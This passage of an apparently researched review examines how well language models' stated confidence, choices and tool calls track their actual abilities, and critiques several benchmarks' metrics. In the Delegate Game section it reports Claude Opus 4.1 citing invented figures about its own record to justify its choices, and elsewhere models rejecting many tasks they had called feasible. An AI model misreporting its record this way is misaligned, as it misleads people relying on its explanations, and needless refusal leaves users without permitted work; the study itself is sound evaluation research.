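| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 71% |

Three values account for between about three-quarters and nine-tenths of replies. The claim that they account for over 78% comes from the lowest figure in this table, Maverick's 78.2%. That claim holds for every model's published average but not for every question set, since Maverick's share on MMLU alone was 76.5%. GPT-5.2's published average is slightly off, because its results on the three sets average 83.5%.

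Michael and colleagues also found this clustering, but it depended on the task. On LifeEval, which asks about lifespans, 91% of the confidences stated by chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% for reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a multiple of five for only 18% of those questions, but for every question in HaluEval, where it judged ready-made answers. Fewer than 1% of the token probabilities in the study were multiples of five.

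Dai and Wang suspect that models favour round numbers because these are common in training text. Reading the probabilities of the digits can recover some of the lost detail. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages the possible first digits after the decimal point, weighting each by its probability. If a model's probability is split between 0.8 and 0.9, the resulting confidence falls between the two.

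### What clustering does to ECE and AUROC

When most replies state the same confidence, ECE mostly measures the error at that confidence level. Gemini 3.1 Pro states 100% confidence on 68.4% of questions and gets 21% of those wrong. These questions contribute 0.684 × 0.21 = 0.14 of its total ECE of 0.15.

The binning also matters more. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the ECE is 0.082 with ten equal-width bins and 0.051 with ten equal-size bins. Going from ten to twenty equal-width bins raises it to 0.102, an increase of 24%, well above the 13% that Dai and Wang give elsewhere in the paper.

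Clustering limits AUROC through ties. On the 1,000 MMLU questions, Gemini's figures imply this split:

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 549 | 112 |
| Below 100 | 271 | 68 |

A wrong answer with a confidence of 100 ties with every right answer at 100 and outranks every right answer below it. Even if the model ranked everything else perfectly, its AUROC could not exceed 0.59. The same calculation gives limits of 0.63 for GSM8K and 0.64 for TruthfulQA.

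But the published AUROC for Gemini, averaged over the three sets, is 0.79. Qwen3-30B has a smaller conflict of the same kind, with a published value of 0.74 against a limit of about 0.69, so some of these figures must be wrong. GPT-5.2's accuracy of 78% on GSM8K also looks low for school-level problems, which may point to grading errors. The clustering has independent support, but the discrimination results are provisional until someone recalculates them from the raw replies.

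### Do other scales work better?

Dai and Wang repeated the test with finer and coarser scales, converting every reply to a number between 0 and 1. They measured discrimination mainly by meta-d′, where higher is better. The averages over seven models were:

| Scale | Meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

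All seven models scored best on the 0–20 scale, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The 0–20 scale may work best because it has 21 steps, the same as the number of multiples of five from 0 to 100. The gain over the 0–100 scale is small, equivalent to a rise in AUROC from about 0.86 to 0.87 if confidence in right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width.

Part of the gain may also come from the measure, which counts a reply as confident if it is above a cut-off such as 0.9. Any number from 91 up qualifies on the 0–100 scale, but only 19 and 20 do on the 0–20 scale, and only 5 on the 0–5 scale. So the scales differ in which replies count as confident, as well as in how well the model uses them. The M-ratio has a further problem, which Cacioli has criticised: Dai and Wang calculate d′ from right and wrong answers instead of from a two-way task.

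The 0–20 scale lowered ECE for every model, but much of the drop could come from how the confidence scores were binned. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins containing equal numbers of answers.

Unusual scales did more damage. Raising the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60 lowered the average M-ratio of the six main models from 0.77 to 0.58. The models kept giving high numbers, and 95 on a scale from 60 to 100 converts to only 0.875. On a scale from 3 to 38, multiples of five made up more than 58% of each model's replies, although they are only 7 of the 36 allowed numbers. About a fifth of Qwen3-30B's replies fell clearly outside the range.

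### Wording, format and temperature

Small changes in wording matter less than the scale or the context, at least for large models. *Look It Up* (2025) used two wordings to ask GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence between 0 and 1 on 100 questions. The two sets of replies correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. However, one wording could still produce higher confidence overall, because adding 0.1 to every reply would not change the correlation.

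*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that rewording the request for an answer changed stated confidence less (robustness 0.986) than rewording the request for confidence did (0.913). Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less stable, particularly when they had to choose between phrases. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models of 3 to 7 billion parameters to state their confidence as a decimal and as a percentage. All five were overconfident in both formats, but the format changed how overconfident they were.

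The wording of an answer can affect a model's confidence more than whether the answer is right. Kim and Kang gave models ready-made answers to rate. On TriviaQA, models were 11 percentage points more confident in the standard form of a correct answer than in another accepted form of it. Across all four question sets, they were 6 points more confident in a correct answer than in a plausible wrong one.

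Multiple-choice questions reduce some of these effects because the answer is a single letter. With these questions, changing the context never reversed the AUROC comparison and altered it by only 0.04 on average, compared with 0.19 for short written answers. A good multiple-choice result may therefore not carry over to free text. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that token probabilities can look well calibrated in multiple choice but deviate substantially from correctness in free text.

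There is less evidence on whether to ask before or after the answer. Dai and Wang, Karmakar and Chatterjee, and Michael and colleagues all asked for confidence after the answer or in the same reply. The most direct comparison, by Kaddour and colleagues (described earlier), tended to favour asking agents before the task.

*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested the same models with reasoning on and off, on tasks such as detecting unsafe or invented content. When the cut-off on stated confidence was set to allow 1% false alarms, models caught 15.5% of the problem cases with reasoning on and 10% with it off. On several datasets they caught none. This would happen if stated confidence clustered at the top value, because if more than 1% of harmless cases get that value, even the strictest cut-off lets through too many false alarms. Token probabilities worked better than stated confidence when few false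 alarms were allowed.

Written reasoning causes a different problem for token probabilities. Michael and colleagues point out that if a model has already written "therefore the answer should be C", it will then assign a high probability to C, whatever doubts it expressed earlier.

Temperature hardly affected the confidence GPT-5.2 stated. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the M-ratio on MMLU from 0.94 to 0.91. Token probabilities are more sensitive to temperature. Cacioli raised the temperature of three small models from 0.1 to 2.0, and the AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 while accuracy fell. Llama-3-8B-Base's accuracy on TriviaQA dropped from 59.2% to 33.6%. The higher AUROC doesn't mean the models knew more, and anyone who saw only that score would prefer the setting with far more errors.

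### Effects of post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chatbot that follows instructions. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback had distorted token probabilities, though recalibration largely fixed this. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues reported that these models' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their token probabilities. It therefore seemed better to ask a chatbot for its confidence than to calculate it from those probabilities.

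Newer results support this only in some settings. For GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, which tended to be higher. Karmakar and Chatterjee found the reverse on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
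|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.13 | 0.71 |

On easier sets the two methods were closer, and neither was consistently better. The models in the table are small, and small chat models often state nearly the same confidence every time. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

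None of this shows that post-training causes the overconfidence, because that requires a comparison with the same model before post-training. Cacioli's TriviaQA results allow one such comparison, in which Llama-3-8B's token probabilities were slightly less informative after instruction tuning, while its accuracy rose by about 11 points. Kim and Kang also repeated their test on base models and found that the context had a weaker effect. The chat format may add a separate bias. Kim and Kang cite *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), which found that a chat model is more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer attributed to the user.

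Post-training can also improve confidence estimates if it is designed to. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* describes fine-tuning designed to improve stated confidence. This fine-tuning also raised the AUROC of the digit-probability method from 0.84 to 0.88 on familiar kinds of question. Averaging stated confidence over samples that agreed lowered ECE from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar questions and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones.

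### Missing and misgraded replies

Researchers can score a model's stated confidence only if their software can read it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* got a readable stated confidence on only 3 of 50 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, Mistral-7B gave a readable number for 0.2% of film-review questions with one prompt. Its share was above 80% with most other prompts and datasets, so an average over all the prompts would hide the failure.

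Dropping unreadable replies changes the score if they aren't a random sample. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly but gives no readable confidence on 20 of the 100, and only 4 of those 20 answers are correct. On the other 80, it is right 70% of the time and 85% confident, so it looks overconfident by 15 percentage points. If it was equally confident on the missing 20, the true figure is 25 points. Michael and colleagues excluded 54 replies in which models answered "maybe" or said they weren't sure. That was too few to matter much in their study, but this kind of rule specifically removes replies that express doubt.

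How researchers count refusals also affects the result. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 45 right, its accuracy is 90% if the researcher drops the refusals and 45% if they count as failures. Each rule suits some purposes, but two models' scores are comparable only if the same rule applies to both.

Grading errors can be even larger. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Karmakar and Chatterjee used a program that looked for the answer mainly in the first character of the reply. Five models averaged 80% with prompts that asked for just a letter. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy appeared to fall to 14%, because replies began with words such as "Let" or "First". Measured accuracy was 76% when a different program searched the same replies for the final answer. A model that always stated 90% confidence would appear overconfident by 76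 percentage points with the first program and by 14 with the second.

Less obvious choices also change the result. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the official answer, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points. When they read the token probability after the bare question, the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between stated and token confidence changed by 0.18. Such errors can also create a false pattern across models, as in the finding that Cacioli later withdrew.

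### A reporting standard

Kim and Kang, Karmakar and Chatterjee and Dai and Wang all recommend reporting more of the procedure. Their results support a standard along these lines:

- **Several prompts.** Ask for confidence in at least two ways that differ in scale and format, and vary the prompt for the answer as well. Publish the full prompts, the temperature, the reasoning setting and the way of reading any token probabilities.
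- **The spread.** Give the lowest and highest score across prompts next to the average. A claim that one model judges itself better than another should hold for each prompt, on the same questions.
- **Accuracy beside every score.** Report accuracy and mean confidence for the same replies, with both a calibration score and AUROC. List the most common confidence values, since they show whether a few numbers dominate the result.
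- **Missing replies.** Give the share of refusals and unreadable replies for each model and prompt, and state how they count.
- **Hand-checked grades.** Have people check a random sample of each model's answers, including ones the program accepted and ones it rejected. If they find errors in 5% of 200 answers, the true rate is probably between about 2% and 8%.

An invented entry for one model shows how little space this takes:

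| Measure | Average | Range over four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 68–73% |
| Mean confidence | 88% | 83–93% |
| ECE | 0.18 | 0.13–0.22 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Readable replies | 97% | 91–100% |
| Grades confirmed by hand | 190 of 200 | – |

If a second model had an average AUROC of 0.73 and a similar range, this entry would give little evidence that it knew its own abilities better than the first.

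## Do models act on what they say about their abilities?

When a model says it is 95% sure, it may only be repeating a phrase that is common in its training text. That text includes so much human writing about doubt and certainty that the model can produce a convincing report of confidence whether or not anything in the network corresponds to it. Choices are harder to imitate, especially in an unfamiliar game where a bad choice loses points, so researchers also have models make decisions, such as whether to answer a question or pass it on, which tools to call, or how much to bet.

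But a choice depends on more than confidence. Suppose two models each estimate that they have a 60% chance of solving a problem. One passes it on because it avoids risks, and the other keeps it because the user asked for help. Anyone who saw only the choices would conclude that the second model was more confident. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, models turned down some contracts that they rated more likely than not to succeed. A prompt that warns against mistakes will also make a model decline more often, and a model that has learned to use tools may call one simply because it is available.

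### Games modelled on animal studies

Animals can't state their confidence, so psychologists infer it from behaviour. In one kind of test, an animal does a perception or memory task of varying difficulty and may skip any trial. If it mostly skips the trials it would have got wrong, it seems to have some sense of its own uncertainty. In another kind, researchers check whether the animal prepares for a later need, for example by choosing a tool or storing food. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025; ICLR 2026) adapts both kinds of test for language models.

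The Delegate Game is a version of the skipping test. A model first answers all the questions normally to give a baseline. In the game, the prompt begins with 50 other questions and shows which of them a teammate got right. The model then answers each new question or delegates it to the teammate, with the goal of maximising the number of questions the team gets right. If the model's chance of being right on a question is p and the teammate is right a share t of the time, the model should answer whenever p is greater than t.

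For example, suppose the model gets 80% of one half of the questions right and 20% of the other half, while the teammate gets 50% of each half right. Each would score 50% alone. If the model delegates only the half where it scores 20%, the team scores 65%.

Ackerman tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on 447 science questions from GPQA and 500 factual questions from SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. The main measure is the correlation between whether a model chose to answer a question and whether it had answered it correctly at baseline. A model could produce this correlation just by noticing, for example, that longer questions tend to be harder, so Ackerman controlled for the question's length, its share of non-alphabetic characters, its subject and, for GPQA, human ratings of its difficulty. For models that reveal token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled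 for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would get the question right.

Many models still had a significant correlation, and newer models tended to do better than older ones. But the correlation never exceeded 0.3, and few models had a significant one on all four versions of the questions. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games with 11 models, gives a highest correlation of 0.32 before any correction for surface cues. A model that can answer 50 of 100 questions could get a correlation of 0.32 by keeping 33 of those 50 and 17 of the 50 it can't answer.

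These correlations are low partly because the models' baseline token probabilities only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.5 to 0.75. Ackerman therefore also measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the four options at baseline, and correlated that with the decision to delegate. For the best model, this correlation was nearly 0.5. Models seem to act on some of their uncertainty, even where it poorly predicts whether they are right.

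This uncertainty may still reflect how hard a question is for language models in general. Unlike the study by Yang and colleagues, the Delegate Game doesn't control for an unrelated model's success rate.

### Surface cues and the habit of answering

Surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. In nearly 30% of the cases where a cue predicted delegation, the model was actually more accurate on questions with that cue. For example, several models tended to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them.

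Ackerman asked models directly how confident they were of getting each question right. Their stated confidence followed surface cues even more closely than their choices in the game did and, in most cases, followed the baseline uncertainty less closely. This is fairly direct support for using choices, although the type of choice matters. In a simpler game with no teammate, where models could pass or could answer for a gain or loss of one point, their choices were more closely tied to how hard they thought the question would be for people.

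Even models whose confidence was useful often played the game badly. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the only model whose team beat both the model alone and the teammate alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Some models were very reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record. OpenAI's models leaned significantly towards answering themselves in 15 of 16 tests, GPT-5 most of all.

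xAI's Grok 3 had the opposite habit. It delegated questions to a teammate who had got only 5 of 50 right, explaining that it wanted to test the teammate. In the same reply it sometimes gave the answer it would have chosen, which was often its baseline answer. It could report what it would say but made poor use of that in the game.

Models' explanations for their choices are no more trustworthy than their stated confidence. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes cited its own record on the first 50 questions, although the prompt hadn't told it which of its answers were right. It claimed to have got 22% right in one reply, where it delegated the question, and 64% in another, where it answered. Ackerman suspects that the model was adjusting the figures to fit the choice it was about to make.

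A model's strong tendency to answer or delegate can also hide its self-knowledge. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, 8 of the 11 models were significantly more accurate in the game than at baseline on multiple-choice GPQA, but only 2 were on short-answer SimpleQA. Most models' choices correlated with their baseline results on both sets, which suggests they had some self-knowledge on SimpleQA too. But GPT-4o answered too many SimpleQA questions itself, while Claude Haiku 3 and Sonnet 3 delegated too many. Models showed similar tendencies in a version of the game without a teammate, so they weren't simply misjudging the teammate.

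Two details of the design complicate these results. When models chose to answer, nearly 30% of their answers differed from their baseline answers, so baseline results are an imperfect guide to what a model could do in the game. Models also chose between answering and delegating in a single step, so a model with a strong candidate answer might give it instead of delegating, without any self-assessment. When Ackerman had several models decide before answering, the correlation with baseline uncertainty was weaker but mostly remained.

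### Avoiding an answer the model can't see

The Second Chance Game is based on the other kind of animal test, in which success depends on anticipating one's own behaviour. The model sees a question from the baseline test, is told that its earlier answer was wrong, and has to give a different one. The prompt doesn't show the earlier answer, so the model has to work out what it would have said to avoid repeating it.

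Models sometimes change their answers merely because the prompt is different. To allow for this, Ackerman ran a neutral version in which the prompt says that the earlier response was lost. If a model changes a share g of its answers in the game and a share b in the neutral version, its score is:

(g − b) / (1 − b)

A model that changes 60% of its answers in the game and 20% in the neutral version scores 0.5. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

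A model could also raise its score by answering at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed checks against all three on both multiple-choice sets. For example, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* reports that when GPT-4o changed an answer on the factual questions, it chose the option with the second-highest baseline probability 73% of the time, and an implausible option would rarely rank that high.

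GPT-4.1 did well here but was among the models that kept too many questions in the Delegate Game. Anticipating an answer and judging whether it is right seem to be different skills, which fits the earlier finding that models predict their own behaviour better than their own correctness. Models were also more likely to change the answers they had been least sure of, although those should be the hardest to anticipate. Ackerman takes this as a sign that if models simulate their answers, they do it differently from people.

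### Limits that models set for themselves

Another way to compare words with behaviour is to check whether a model keeps to limits it has defined itself. In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) asked each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write 450 tasks that it could do and 450 that it couldn't. The reasons a task was infeasible included missing context, too much computation, vague wording and malicious intent. Each model later received 800 of its own tasks, 400 of each kind, and could answer each one or reject it with a reason. A model was consistent if it answered the tasks it had written as feasible and rejected the others for the original reason.

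The models were consistent on 70% to 80% of tasks, depending on the model and the prompt. The paper's abstract says that even leading models are unsure of their capabilities "more than 80% of the time", but these results imply that the figure is 20% to 30%.

Part of the inconsistency is in why a model says it can't do a task, rather than whether it can. Mistral Large wrote tasks meant to have missing or incoherent context, but when later given those tasks, it cited that problem only 17% of the time. Judging from the other published scores, it answered only about a fifth of them and rejected most of the rest for a different reason.

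Kale and Nadadur also measure which way models err. They compare the share of "feasible" tasks that a model later rejects (over) with the share of "infeasible" tasks that it later answers (under):

confidence balance = (over − under) / max(over, under)

A model scores 1 whenever "under" is zero and "over" is above zero, so a score of 1 can reflect only slight overconfidence. GPT-4o scored 1 on tasks testing the limits of its expertise and computation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1 on tasks testing ethical limits. The other scores imply that GPT-4o rejected about 18% of the tasks it had written as feasible, and Claude rejected about 56%.

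Perfect consistency wouldn't show that a model knows its abilities, because the test never checks whether the answers are right. A model that wrote a task it believed it could do, then answered it wrongly, would count as consistent. A model asked for an impossible task might also write a possible one by mistake and later solve it. It would then count as inconsistent, even though solving the task was the right response. The ethical tasks mostly test what a model is willing to do, as with the refusals that Ezra and colleagues asked models to predict.

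### Tools a model says it needs and tools it calls

If a user asks for the capital of France and today's weather there, a model should need to look up the weather but not the capital. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, use tasks like this to compare the tools models say they need with the tools they use. Their dataset, KAware, has 1,076 tasks, of which 310 require tools for every part, 398 for none and 368 for some. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.

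In the "saying" test, a model lists the tools it would need but can't run any of them. In the "doing" test, it works on the task normally while the researchers record which tools it calls. Both tests compare the model's set of tools, X, with the set that the task requires, T:

score = number of tools in both X and T / number of tools in X or T

A model that calls a search engine and a weather service for the question about France gets 0.5, because only one of the two was necessary. If a task requires no tools, the score is 1 when the model names or calls none and 0 otherwise. The average score on those 398 tasks is therefore just the share on which the model used no tool. Some of the results, as percentages, were:

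| Model | No tool required: saying | No tool required: doing | Tools required: saying | Tools required: doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.22 | 58.54 | 96.56 | 81.45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.09 | 32.66 | 97.96 | 93.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 44.72 | 14.45 | 98.39 | 96.24 |
| GPT-4o | 24.37 | 46.48 | 99.41 | 83.87 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 24.62 | 18.93 | 97.65 | 97.19 |
| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | 8.04 | 45.48 | 98.71 | 57.26 |

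When a task needed no tool, GPT-5 almost always said so, but it still called one about four times in ten. GPT-4o had the opposite problem and often named tools that it then didn't call. So it isn't generally true that models know what they need and fail to act on it.

Whether GPT-5.5 said it needed a tool hardly predicted whether it called one. On tasks that required no tool, it called none 33% of the time when it had said it needed none, and 31% of the time when it had said it needed one. The corresponding figures for GPT-5 were 59% and 57%, but the 57% is based on only about 23 tasks.

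A general tendency to call tools, whether or not they are needed, may explain much of the "doing" score. With thinking on, Qwen3-235B did far better on tasks that required tools and far worse on tasks that didn't, as we would expect if it had just become more likely to call tools. Li and colleagues interpret the improvement on tool-dependent tasks as reasoning helping the model act on what it knows. The drop on the other tasks makes that explanation less convincing, because a better sense of when it needs a tool should have helped with both.

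The labels also don't reflect any particular model's limits, because every model gets the same ones. Li and colleagues classified each tool by whether it does something that language models in general can't do, such as fetching live data, reading private records, changing something in the outside world or handling very large files. A small model that translates badly would be right to call a translation tool, but the test would count this as an error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between what models can and can't do will move as models improve.

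A mismatch between saying and doing doesn't depend on the labels in this way, because it compares the model's statements with its own actions. But the labels don't show whether the statement or the action was the mistake, and it may be that neither was. A model can say that it doesn't need a calculator and still use one to check its work, especially if there is no penalty for the call. Extra calls didn't necessarily prevent success, either. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max completed 96% of the tasks that required no tool, even though it called tools on 81% of those tasks.

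### Does it help to show a model its own scores?

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) is a preprint by an independent researcher, and several of its measures don't mean what their names suggest. It tests 16 models on questions from eight domains, such as arithmetic, logic and spatial reasoning. It labels weak domains separately for each model, generally counting a domain as weak if the model's accuracy there is below that model's own median. Each model then works on tasks with two parts from different domains, and for each part it can go ahead alone, use a tool or defer to someone else.

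The main measure is the rate of confident failures, which is the share of weak-domain parts where the model goes ahead alone and gets the answer wrong. Wang measured this under four conditions. The last two columns below are for parts from all domains and average over 11 of the models, and the accuracy figures are calculated from the published averages:

| Condition | Confident failures | Share of parts the model handled alone | Accuracy on those parts |
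|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.600 | 89.8% | 36% |
| Model sees its own scores | 0.605 | 84.7% | 37% |
| Scores plus an instruction to use them | 0.514 | 76.5% | 38% |
| Outside program routes the parts | 0.143 | 45.7% | 46% |

Showing models their scores made almost no difference to confident failures. Telling them to act on the scores helped somewhat, but mostly because they handed over more work. Their accuracy on the parts they kept barely rose, so they don't seem to have become much better at choosing what to keep.

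The large drop in the confident failure rate comes when an outside program uses the scores to decide which parts the model may attempt. Wang concludes that safer systems need outside control rather than better self-knowledge. But only parts that the model attempts alone can count as confident failures, so handing parts over lowers the rate even if they later fail. A program that routed every part elsewhere would get a rate of zero while using no information about the model. For the same reason, routing all weak-domain parts elsewhere gives a rate of 0.0% in the paper's simulation.

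A fairer measure is how many parts end up with a right answer. If whoever receives the routed parts is always right, the success rate rises from 42.6% to 75.3%. That assumption is generous, because in a separate check by Wang, the people and tools receiving such parts were right only about half the time. With 50% accuracy on routed parts, the success rate rises from 37% to 47%. Routing the same number of parts at random would already raise it to about 44%, because 50% accuracy is better than the models' 37%. Choosing the parts by domain therefore adds only about 4 of the 10 points.

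Even this smaller benefit is uncertain. Wang reports that models would have failed 61.3% of the routed parts on their own, which is no higher than the overall failure rate of about 63% in the comparison above. If both figures covered the same tasks, the routing would have done no better than chance at finding likely failures. In one analysis, requests to the models also failed for 28% of the parts. Counting those as wrong answers reduces the drop in confident failures from 73% to 56%. According to the dataset's documentation, some official answers may also be incorrect because a planned check of them was not complete.

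The definition has less effect on the finding that scores alone didn't help, because models in that condition had no limit on how much they could hand over. But the finding doesn't show that a model can't use knowledge of its limits, since a model may treat a list of scores as background information until the prompt includes instructions for using them.

### An accuracy gap that isn't overconfidence

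Wang also reports that every model was overconfident, on the evidence of a measure called the MIRROR gap. For each domain, this takes the model's accuracy when it has to place a bet on its answer and its accuracy when it answers freely, and averages the absolute difference:

gap = average over domains of |accuracy with a bet − accuracy without a bet|

This formula doesn't include confidence, so it can't measure overconfidence. It also can't be negative, so a positive value for every model is unsurprising. For Llama 3.3 70B, for example, the value reflects a difference in accuracy between two prompts, since the model got 76.7% of questions right with a bet and 49.9% without.

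Some of the difference comes from the answer format. In a check on three models, asking for a fixed layout without a bet raised accuracy by 4 percentage points on average, and adding the bet raised it by another 10. Grading may also contribute, since a program can extract an answer more reliably from a fixed layout than from free text.

The same gap feeds into a "knowing-doing index":

index = gap − (1 − rate of confident failures)

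Wang reads a negative value as a sign that the model knows better than it acts, and 13 of the 16 models have one. But the index falls as confident failures become rarer. With a typical gap of 0.17, scores would range from −0.83 for a model that never failed confidently to 0.17 for one that always did. DeepSeek-V3 has the highest score, and its rate of confident failures was 100%. Wang calls the index a secondary diagnostic, but it can't support the claim that models fail to act on what they know.

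### Why a simple bet doesn't measure confidence

The bets themselves look like a better source of information about confidence. After answering, the model stakes between 1 and 10 points, gains them if it is right and loses them if it is wrong. If it stakes w points and has a probability p of being right, its expected gain is:

p × w − (1 − p) × w = w(2p − 1)

When p is above 0.5, the bracket is positive and every extra point staked adds to the expected gain. When p is below 0.5, every extra point adds to the expected loss. A model that wants the most points should therefore stake 10 whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and 1 whenever it is more likely wrong:

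| Probability of being right | Expected gain, stake of 1 | Expected gain, stake of 5 | Expected gain, stake of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 9.0 |

A model that is 55% sure and one that is 95% sure should both stake 10, so the best bet shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below 50%. If a model stakes 6, we can't tell from the stake alone whether it is avoiding risk or treating the stake as an ordinary rating from 1 to 10 and ignoring the payoffs.

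This matters because Wang converts the stakes to a scale from 0 to 1 and treats them as probabilities when calculating ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a model correctly estimates that it has a 60% chance of being right on each question, and bets 10 every time to maximise its points. Its stakes are converted to a confidence of 1, giving a calibration error of 0.4 and an expected Brier score of 0.40. Reporting 0.6 would have given no systematic calibration error and an expected Brier score of 0.24. The model would look badly overconfident because it chose the bets that maximised its points. Wang acknowledges that the betting rule isn't strictly proper, which means it doesn't reward honest reports of probability. Calculating a Brier score from the bets afterwards doesn't fix this, because the model chose them to earn points under the original rule.

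Another of the benchmark's tests has the same limitation. The model gains 3 points for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and gains 1 for skipping. If p is the probability the model assigns to its answer being right, answering has an expected gain of 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1, which is more than 1 only when p is above 0.5. A decision to skip therefore suggests that p is below 0.5, but doesn't distinguish 0.4 from 0.1. To estimate p more precisely, researchers would have to vary the reward for skipping and find the point at which the model switches from answering to skipping.

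The benchmark measures confidence through bets, skipping, choosing between an easy and a hard question, calling tools, and hedging in free text. If all five reflected the same underlying confidence, they should agree on which questions a model finds hard. For the eight models with enough data, the average rank correlation between the measures ranged from −0.06 to 0.36, and was below 0.17 for seven of the eight. Coarse measures such as skip-or-answer would correlate imperfectly even if the model's confidence were clear. But with agreement this low, a result from one measure may not hold for another.

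A payoff based on the Brier score would make the size of the bet informative about the model's confidence. The model could stake any number w from 0 to 1, gaining 2w − w² points for a right answer and losing w² for a wrong one. Its expected score would be highest when w equals p, its probability of being right, so a model that maximizes this score would stake 0.55 when it is 55% sure and 0.95 when it is 95% sure.
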